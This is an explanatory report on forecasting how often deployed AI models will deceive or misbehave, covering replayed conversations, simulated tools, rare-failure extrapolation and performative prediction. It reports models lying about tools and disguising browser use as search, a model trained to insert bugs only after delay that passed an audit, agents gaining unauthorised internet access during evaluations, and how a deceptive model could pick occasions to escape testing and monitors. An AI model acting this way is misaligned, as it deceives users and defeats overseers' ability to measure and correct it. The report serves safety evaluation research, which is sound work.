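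Then they added population-based training, a common technique that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Learners that happened to cooperate were earning points from their earlier cooperation when scores were compared, so they scored well and the method copied them. Selection could therefore favor cooperation without any learner needing to look ahead. A different method, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five experiments without any population, apparently because it associated cooperating with the good situations that its own earlier cooperation had produced.

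In a simulated news site, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also shifted readers' interests further. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so tests of weaker ones would have missed it. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations change readers, it shows that training can exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is on real sites.

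They also tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its investment. This worked well in the simple tests, with a few exceptions, and failed on the news site.

Developers who train agents on whole tasks usually want them to change their own inputs. An agent that repairs a broken build, for example, should get credit when the next test passes. This becomes a problem when the agent can earn the same credit by making the test easier. Selection between releases could work like the population in the experiment. Suppose a company tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best user ratings. If users give higher ratings to a version that has talked them out of checking its work, the company will tend to keep that version, though nobody intended to reward that behavior.

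### A model that selects its own occasions

Nothing in this section so far has required a model that deceives on purpose. A model that does, and that prefers to deceive when it is likely to succeed, could wait for a good opportunity. If one arises in one run in 1,000 and the model always takes it, there will be one incident per 1,000 runs on average, and a tester who watches 500 runs has a 61% chance of seeing none. The model could also create opportunities, for example by asking for access that the task seems to justify. If it manages this in one run in 20, the average rises to about 51 incidents per 1,000 runs. In both cases, its behaviour in ordinary situations could be flawless.

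An agent that can choose which situations it meets resembles an attacker who picks the worst context, except that it already has the credentials an outsider would have to steal. If the developer starts monitoring the agent's preferred situation, the agent can move to its next choice.

It also breaks the weighted average. A developer can measure the deception rate and the weights separately, then multiply them, only if the rate in a situation doesn't depend on how the agent got there. In the access example, 9.5% of runs reach wider access. Suppose that in half of those the agent arranges the access in order to deceive people, and then does so, while in the other half the access comes up in normal work and the agent stays honest. A tester who places the agent in a situation with wider access measures a deception rate of zero, multiplies it by the correct occupancy, and forecasts no incidents,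 although 4.8% of runs in real use contain one.

A model can be trained to wait before misbehaving. Anthropic deliberately trained one to slip in bugs only after several sessions with the same memory file, and it passed the company's pre-release audit. It is much less clear whether ordinary training produces anything similar, and there are several reasons to doubt that current models behave this way.

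Models show few signs of having aims of their own. When Anthropic had copies of a model talk to each other, they sometimes invented a small task, but dropped it within a few turns and drifted into loops with no visible purpose. The company describes this as a lack of directedness when no one sets an objective. This is modest evidence, since a chat with a copy of itself may offer a model nothing worth pursuing. The states these conversations repeatedly ended in also look more like habits than plans, and they changed from one model generation to the next.

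A scheme that spans many steps also requires a stable goal. Menon and colleagues argue that agents' inability to stick to goals over long contexts currently limits the risk of deception. Several models in their experiments adopted whatever goal the transcript suggested. But the newer models they tested kept an assigned goal for 30 steps under pressure, so this protection is weakening as models improve.

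Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) found no dangerous coherent misaligned goals in the company's models, but it did find limited misalignment that depended on context. This is a developer's assessment of its own products, and it came before the incidents the company disclosed that summer.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. According to Anthropic, the evaluators had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that allowed it to use the internet. All these models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

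These agents reached situations that their testers had given zero weight. This is strong evidence that testers can misjudge how often agents will reach a situation, but weak evidence that the agents had aims beyond their assigned task. An agent given a hacking exercise and told that nothing around it is real might attack a live system just to complete the exercise. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to the transcripts and staff for an investigation.

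### Telling purpose from side effects

Excess access alone wouldn't show that an agent is looking for occasions to deceive, because agents often take more than they need out of habit. A better test would vary something that matters only to a deceiver, such as whether monitoring is visible. The developer could run the same tasks with and without visible monitoring and compare how often the agent gains access it doesn't need. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% per step without visible monitoring would be hard to explain as habit, and about 130 runs in each condition would be enough to suspect such a rise.

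The developer could also grant wider access at random in some runs and compare them with runs in which the agent obtained it itself. If deception is much more common when the agent obtained the access itself, the rate of deception depends on how the agent got access, as in the example above. However, a difficult task might cause both the request for access and a later cover-up of a mistake. Comparing runs on the same task would mostly rule out this explanation.

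Deceptions that share an aim would be even stronger evidence of a purpose. An agent that drifts should go wrong differently from run to run, while a model with a purpose should produce deceptions that serve the same end, even in unrelated jobs.

Clean results are harder to interpret, since a model that waits for a better moment also produces them. Developers could make a clean result informative by adapting the simple tests of Krueger and colleagues, which made the rewarded trick so easy that a learner able to pick it up almost certainly would. For example, developers could build tasks in which waiting a few steps, or asking for one extra permission, makes undetected deception easy and rewarding. A capable model that passes up many such chances is probably not looking for them, unless it can tell they are staged.

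These tests would also have to last long enough. Menon and colleagues' longest simulations ran for a few dozen steps, while some agents now work for hours. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous systems fail, notes that developers have tried most alignment methods only on fairly short tasks. It discusses proposals to keep an agent to its objective by splitting a long job into parts that are easier to align or by training the agent to reassess its course periodically. The literature it cites contains no benchmark for whether either method works over hours or days.

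## Forecasting from replayed conversations

A developer's logs are a large record of the situations in which its current model is used, and they are available before the next release. In a replay, the developer gives the new model recorded conversations with the old one and measures the new model's next response. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a forecasting method based on replays, called deployment simulation, and tested it on the company's own releases.

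In terms of the weighted average, a replay estimates

Σ (w_old × r_new), summed over all contexts.

A replay forecast combines the new model's rates with how often each situation occurred in the old model's logs. For the hypothetical fleet's next model, which halves every deception rate, even a perfect replay would forecast the 14.45 incidents a day calculated earlier and miss any change in supervision.

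### How the method works

1. Sample prefixes. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which makes up the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. Regenerate the response. The new model answers each prefix in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Audit. An automated system searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
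4. Estimate rates. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, write fixed grading instructions for each kind, and have another model grade the responses. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. Check after release. The same graders go through real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The graders judged only the last response in each conversation.

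Some of these behaviours are common. The graders flagged GPT-5.4 for lying about tools in about one response in 480, which is about 200 times the invented fleet's deception rate in chat. The fleet's rate would be realistic only if it counted only the most serious lies.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and outcomes also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so the old model's rates would probably correlate strongly with the new model's too.

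A harder test is whether the replay can forecast which behaviours will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's challenging prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. They covered nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

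Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change. Excluding extremism, the replay is right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven, a much smaller gap.

The 13 cases were also selected in hindsight, since a developer can't know before a release which rates will change a lot, only which ones the replay forecasts will. Based on the published rates, the replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. The direction was right in ten of them, and the actual change was that large in seven. In one of the two cases where the replay got the direction wrong, it forecast that help with violent crime would fall by more than half with GPT-5.2, but it rose by a quarter.

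The simplest competitor is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Against that assumption, the replay showed no overall gain. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score for GPT-5.4 was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Five of the behaviours explain most of what happened:

| Incidents per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, real |
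|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless requests to confirm) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real counts, which gives most weight to errors on common behaviours. The replay therefore gained a large advantage from its excellent forecast for lying about tools, but lost almost exactly as much from its poor forecast for fabricated facts. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting the action as a search, decided the overall comparison.

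Replaying conversations predicted rates better than assuming no change mainly when the rates changed substantially. The replay was closer for eight of the eleven behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Assuming no change also cannot alert a developer that a behaviour will become more common. The replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which is the kind of result that could delay a release.

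The team registered two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts, but only the first, on 6 March 2026, came before the model's release. It registered the second on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic and one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set did not clearly beat either competitor. The second clearly beat the forecasts from challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the team later found an error in how it had calculated those forecasts, and correcting it left only a marginal advantage (p = 0.047). The team also corrected a mistyped rate that had made the replay look more accurate, and it reported all three versions. It made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

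There is less evidence for the audit in step 3. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is a single case, because the team knows of no other new misalignment in those months of ChatGPT traffic, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because the conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, which was the forecast, and r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own. Then

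real rate / forecast = [real rate / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

The first bracket is the environment error. Both of its terms use the same model and the same kind of conversation, so any difference between them must come from the replay's machinery. The second bracket is the prefix error. Its terms use the same model and machinery and differ only in the source of the conversations.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so at least a factor of eight must have come from the environment. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

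That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. A developer can also measure the environment error before a release by replaying the old model's conversations to the old model and comparing the resulting rates with its real ones. It could then correct the forecast for the new model, if the error is about the same for both models. That might not hold if the new model uses tools differently.

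The two errors can also cancel out. If the environment halves a forecast and the old prefixes double it, the forecast will be correct. Some of the good forecasts may therefore be partly due to luck, and fixing only the environment could make a few of them worse.

The prefix error in OpenAI's consumer chats, a factor of 2.5, is one of the few measurements of how much a changing mix of situations matters to a real AI product. It was the largest error among 20 behaviours, and many of the others were much smaller. It is similar in size to the error in the fleet, where a replay's forecast would be too low by a factor of two to four if coders stopped supervising 3,000 to 9,000 sessions a day.

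The prefix error combines endogenous and exogenous change. OpenAI took the GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the holidays, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March. Students had returned from their holidays by then, and GPT-5.4's users may have adapted their prompts to it. The prefixes also contain the models' own earlier replies, so a prefix from a GPT-5.4 conversation differs from an older one even if the user would have typed the same words. The design provides no way to separate these effects.

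Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more situations and even out seasonal effects, but they later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better. More recent prefixes would reduce the exogenous part of the error but do little for the endogenous part, because even yesterday's conversations with the old model contain no reactions to the new one.

### Traffic and failures that the replay misses

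The main study covered consumer chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, the API through which other companies build products, the Codex coding agent, OpenAI's own staff, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If the invented fleet's developer made the same exclusions, it would replay only ordinary chat, which causes 9 of the 28.9 incidents a day. The two coding contexts cause the other 69%.

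Within the traffic it covers, the replay checks one response per prefix, so it can't show how a user would have answered that response or what the new model would have done five turns later. OpenAI says that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. That is plausible for ordinary chats, which are often short. Checking only one response is a more serious limitation for agents, because an agent's earlier actions determine much of what it encounters later.

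Halving the fleet's incident rate in chats gives 1 in 200,000, which is exactly OpenAI's limit for sampling. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 chats would produce one incident on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million replays would have about a one in ten chance of including a case.

Old conversations also contain only requests that people thought worth making to the old model. If the next model is the first that can reliably manage someone's calendar, the logs will contain few such requests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden, large change in what a model can do. The four models they studied came out within about seven months, and the largest changes between them may have been small compared with the arrival of the first agents that work unsupervised.

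These gaps are easier to accept because models seldom recognise replays as tests. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 98.9–100% of conventional tests as evaluations, against 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62–76% of samples from alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real traffic. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would therefore distort the results of a conventional evaluation, but probably not those of a replay.

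### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's session is much harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one session, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the damage the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to play the part of the tools. It received each command from the agent and wrote a plausible result. The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, all from cases where the researchers still had the complete state of the code. The simulator had four aids:

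- the original session, so that an identical command could get the identical result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands that needed no network;
- a database of past commands and their results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions to GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones.

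This is a good result for a first attempt, but GPT-5.4 both wrote and judged the simulated results, and a stronger judge might notice flaws that it can't. The first of the aids also helps least in sessions where the new model takes a different path from the old one, and those sessions matter most if the new model tends to get into new situations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a pre-release replay of internal coding sessions in which GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. Nearly all of the difference was minor. Staff reviewed the flagged sessions and found some specific causes, such as GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own or making changes when the user had only asked a question. About 0.01% of sessions reached the second-highest severity level with either model, and none reached the highest.

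At a rate of 0.01%, even 120,000 sessions would contain only about a dozen serious cases, too few for the replay to distinguish models whose rates differ somewhat. The count also depends on the monitor, which caught 97.6% of serious cases in a small set of known examples. When the researchers removed the matching category from its instructions to imitate unforeseen misbehaviour, it rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious. OpenAI presents the result as evidence about its internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose work differs.

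Newer models may recognise that a replayed conversation is a simulation. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described replaying fixed conversations as one way to compare models when users and tasks keep changing. It also warned that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal that a session is artificial. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reports that Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

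It is hard to predict whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested will make a forecast too high or too low. OpenAI found that models which often reason about oversight obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Some apparent signs of suspicion also have other causes. In a discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one commenter explained that models mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. This also happens in real work, which may be why replays without simulated tools prompt fewer such remarks than real use does.

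### Replaying old public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that Sheahan and Carroll also used. They had three newer models answer 100,000 of the chats. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

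Replaying WildChat conversations in effect tests badly outdated weights, because the model is current and only the mix of conversations is old. Sheahan and Carroll note that two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and that 3% are just a greeting. The moderate loss of accuracy suggests that the exact mix of chats doesn't matter much for ordinary conversational failures. Calculator hacking, which no model in 2023 is known to have shown, appeared in GPT-5.1's answers to WildChat at about its real rate.

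Forecasts seem to have been worse for the six kinds of misalignment connected with agents, but how much worse is uncertain. The post reports 37-fold larger errors for them, and a separate statistical score was also significantly worse. The 37-fold figure can't be an average of the usual error factors, because the average across all eight kinds would then be at least 28, and the post puts it at 3.6.

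Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error was about three times larger without the reasoning.

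Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and for those models the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Brief, old chats might indicate how safe a model is in general. Or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as weak handling of uncertainty, and only slightly reflect the rare and dangerous ones Petri was designed to find.

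### Reweighting old conversations

A developer who expects the mix to change doesn't have to accept the old weights. It can count each replayed task more or less than once, according to how much more or less common its context will become:

R ≈ (1/n) × Σ (w_new / w_old) × h, summed over the n replayed tasks,

where h is 1 if the model deceived people in that task and 0 if it didn't. If supervised coding is going to halve, each supervised session counts as half a session. With the right weights the estimate is correct on average, however different the old mix was. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which applies the same formula to a model's answers instead of to contexts, gives the main condition. Whatever can occur under the new distribution must also have had some chance of occurring under the old one.

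If the fleet's developer replays 100,000 random tasks to the model that halves every rate, about 100 of them will be unsupervised runs. At the new rate of 1 in 200, the developer should expect an average of 0.5 incidents among those runs. If it also expects the share of unsupervised runs to grow tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, it must multiply the number of incidents it finds in them by ten.

| Incidents found in the 100 runs | Chance | Reweighted estimate for unsupervised runs, per million tasks |
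|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 100 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 200 or more |

Unsupervised runs cause 50 of the 59 daily incidents under the new mix. The estimate can never equal 50, and most of the time it would lead the developer to conclude that these runs add nothing.

The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, wouldn't reveal the problem. It estimates how many equally weighted observations would be as informative as the reweighted ones, and is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 92,000 out of 100,000, which looks adequate. But the formula measures only how uneven the weights are, so it doesn't reflect that nearly all the incidents come from 100 runs.

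If the logs contain the rare context, the developer can fix this by sampling it on purpose. Ten days of logs contain 10,000 unsupervised runs. Replaying all of them would produce about 50 incidents, give or take seven, for a tenth of the effort of the random replay. Williams and colleagues similarly propose estimating rare failures by oversampling cases where misalignment is likely, then correcting for the skew.

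The developer can then calculate the risk for any weights. In the fleet, each 1,000 daily sessions that move from supervised coding to unsupervised runs add about five incidents to the 14.45. The developer can get this rate from the replay but needs another source for the number of sessions that will move.

The formula can't account for a context that the logs don't contain. Suppose the company launches its public inbox agent together with the new model. The inbox's old weight is zero, so the formula would divide by zero for any inbox task. But the sample contains no inbox tasks, so the calculation runs without an error and leaves the inbox out of the estimate.

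Reweighting also assumes that new tasks in a context resemble the old ones. The 1,000 runs coders already left unsupervised may be quite unlike the 9,000 they would hand over next. The reweighted forecast of 59 is three times too high if they hand over their safest sessions first, as in the earlier example, and too low if they hand over harder ones. Dividing the contexts more finely would help, but it would leave fewer replayed tasks in each.

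### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Even in a well-sampled context, some failures can be too rare to appear in any replay. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast these failures from the queries most likely to cause them. A few queries usually account for most of the risk, and a query can have a small but measurable chance of a harmful answer even if it has never produced one.

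They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate p for each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest p. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000.
3. Draw a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

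Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Extending the line gives about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. Someone who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

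Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny because they were for one exact sentence, and the average absolute errors were below 0.02.

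Underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate can falsely reassure a developer. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries. In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

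Estimating p takes the most computation, since a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts needs tens of thousands of attempts to measure directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that needs far fewer. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times likelier to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, while 500 ordinary samples would most likely include no harmful answer. It requires the model's weights, which most people outside the developer don't have.

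Such small probabilities matter because people repeat requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely response to each. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

The researchers then used the individual probabilities to forecast the worst case among new queries. If F is the share of queries whose p is below some danger level, the chance that at least one of n new queries reaches that level is 1 − F^n. They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, and the estimate predicted the other 70% well. But they had split the set at random, so the new queries were of the same kind as the old ones.

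Jones and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly. Their test and deployment queries come from one distribution, and only the number of queries grows. They note that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may put it to new uses, but leave both to later work. If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, the chance of at least one among 20,000 queries is 18%. If attackers make dangerous queries ten times as common, the chance rises to 86%, and fitting the line more carefully would not have predicted this increase.

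The assumption can fail without any attacker. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 5 in a trillion of responding harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When the question was reworded to ask for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. If users' phrasing drifts after a release, the worst queries in the old sample may be a poor guide to the worst ones in the new traffic.

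Jones and colleagues suggest also using the method during deployment. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in current traffic and repeatedly extrapolate from the latest queries to estimate how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. The test queries would then reflect any changes in use that the release had caused so far.

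## Learning from releases how the mix responds

Releasing a model lets a developer observe the mix of tasks that the model brings about, which a replay cannot do. Each release adds one observation of the distribution map. How much the developer can infer from it about the next model depends on how the map behaves between the models already released.

### Stable models and safest models

The theory starts with *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt. The paper measures a model by its performative risk, which is the R(m) used earlier, except that any loss can replace the deception rate. A loss is a number for how badly the model did on one case.

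A model is performatively stable if, on the mix that follows its release, no other available model would have a lower risk. It is performatively optimal if no other available model, released instead, would have a lower risk on the mix that would then follow. A model can be either one without being the other.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) adapts the example to bank loans. The bank's model has one setting, θ, and predicts that an applicant with strong finances will repay with probability 0.5 + θ and one with weak finances with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.5 + (μ + εθ) and 0.5 − (μ + εθ), where μ is the difference that finances make on their own and ε is how strongly the prediction itself affects repayment, perhaps because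 a good prediction earns a lower interest rate.

The stable setting is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ at 0.2 and ε at 0.25, the results are:

| Model | θ | Predicted chance that a strong applicant repays | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

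The stable model's predictions exactly match the repayment rates that follow, so new data give the bank no reason to change it. The optimal model overstates the strong applicants' chances of repaying by ten percentage points but still has the smallest error, because its extreme predictions push people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. This hurts the weak applicants, who repay 20% of the time under the optimal model and 23.3% under the stable one. "Optimal" means only that the model minimizes the chosen loss, so a developer who wants the safest model has to include the harm in the loss.

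A developer can check whether a model is stable by releasing it and seeing whether any other model would do better on the traffic that follows. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the developer would need to know the mix that every other model would produce to confirm that the released model is optimal.

### Retraining on the latest traffic

Developers have good reasons to keep training on recent data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance (2026)* describes an experiment with 81 language models trained on 4.68 million prompts people sent to a deployed model. People's use of these systems changed considerably over time, which affected the performance of models trained on earlier prompts.

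In the loan example, a bank that starts at θ = 0.2 and refits its model after each release moves to 0.25, then 0.2625, and soon settles near 0.267. This is the stable model, and more rounds of retraining never take the bank to the optimal model at 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the mix responds weakly enough to the model and the loss is well behaved. They also proved that the stable and optimal models are then near each other, though the gap can still be considerable.

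The fleet illustrates how large the difference might be. Suppose the developer can choose between the old model, the model that halves every deception rate, and a third version that deceives people 60% as often as the old one. The third version keeps showing coders what it has changed, so they keep reviewing its work and the mix stays the same. If the developer releases the halved-rate model instead, coders move 9,000 sessions a day to unsupervised runs.

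| Incidents per million tasks | On the mix that follows the old model | On the mix that follows the halved-rate model | On the mix that follows its own release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 28.9 | 118 | 28.9 |
| Halved-rate model | 14.45 | 59 | 59 |
| Third version | 17.3 | 70.8 | 17.3 |

A developer who always picks the best model on the latest traffic will release the halved-rate model. The choice will still look right afterwards, because that model also does best on the new traffic. The model is stable in this sense, yet it has the highest risk of the three. A comparison on fixed traffic leaves out the third version's advantage, which comes from its effect on coders.

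*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, contains an extreme case in which the stable model is the worst model possible. The model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the data respond to it as z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, where lower is better. (The paper leaves the constants open, and these are one choice.) Releasing θ = 1 gives a loss of −0.25. Retraining on the resulting data gives θ = 0.75, which has a loss of −0.28 on those data, so retraining appears to help. But releasing the new model changes the data again, and its loss rises to −0.14. Each further round brings θ closer to the stable model at zero, where the loss is 0, the highest any released model can have.

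Every step in that sequence would pass a test on the latest data. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to people in an online echo chamber, who hear their ideas confirmed and never learn how those ideas would fare elsewhere. They conclude that a developer has to anticipate the response to a model, because retraining adjusts to the response only after it has happened.

### Separating feedback from drift

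If releases show how strongly the mix responds, the developer could calculate the best model instead of drifting towards the stable one. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) gives conditions under which two rounds of retraining are enough. Hardt assumes that the outcome is a stable signal, such as a video's quality, plus β times the model's prediction.

The loan example fits this form. The bank's setting went from 0.2 to 0.25 and then to 0.2625, in steps of 0.05 and 0.0125. The second step is 0.25 times the first, and this ratio is the strength of the feedback. The bank can then work out that μ is 0.2 and move straight to the optimal 0.4.

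But suppose the economy improves between the two rounds, and μ rises from 0.2 to 0.21. The third setting is then 0.2725 instead of 0.2625. The ratio of the steps becomes 0.45, and the formula gives an optimal θ of 1.6, which would mean predicting that strong applicants repay with 210% probability. A small outside change has nearly doubled the estimate of the feedback. Hardt shows more generally that if the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback unless the analyst restricts how they may vary.

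The main result in Hardt's paper is more hopeful. Even if the model's influence is very strong, retraining converges towards the stable signal, provided the developer penalizes extreme predictions heavily enough. If β is 2, each round of ordinary retraining doubles the influence of the previous model's predictions, so the predictions grow without limit. A penalty that divides each new prediction by 5 cuts the factor from 2 to 0.4, and the predictions settle. Hardt also applies this argument to language models that train partly on text from earlier models.

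The result concerns the prediction for each kind of case, and it holds however common each kind becomes. Average harm does depend on how common each kind is, so risk can rise a lot even with convergence in Hardt's sense. The proof also assumes that a release never adds a new kind of case.

Lee and Zrnic study retraining when feedback and outside change happen together, using the blend with weight α on outside forces. They find that retraining on the most recent data keeps up with gradual outside change but not with unpredictable change. In a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, the outside part was either fixed or random in each round. As α grew, retraining did better when the outside part was fixed and worse when it was random. The fixed part helps because it represents people who ignore the model, which steadies the mix. Swings in an AI system's traffic fall between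 these cases, since holidays are predictable and news events aren't. The benchmark here is the stable model, so keeping up with it doesn't guarantee low risk.

### What one mix implies about the next

A developer might not need to predict the new mix exactly. It may be enough to know that the mix can't move far. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, turn this idea into a bound. They assume a limit, ε, on how much the mix can change for each unit of distance between two models. In the fleet's terms,

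R(new) lies within L × ε × d of the new model's risk on the old mix,

where d is the distance between the old and new models and L is how much the loss can change as situations change. The developer can estimate the risk on the old mix by replay, so only the response of the mix remains uncertain. If the mix didn't respond at all, a single release would settle the risk of every possible model, apart from sampling error.

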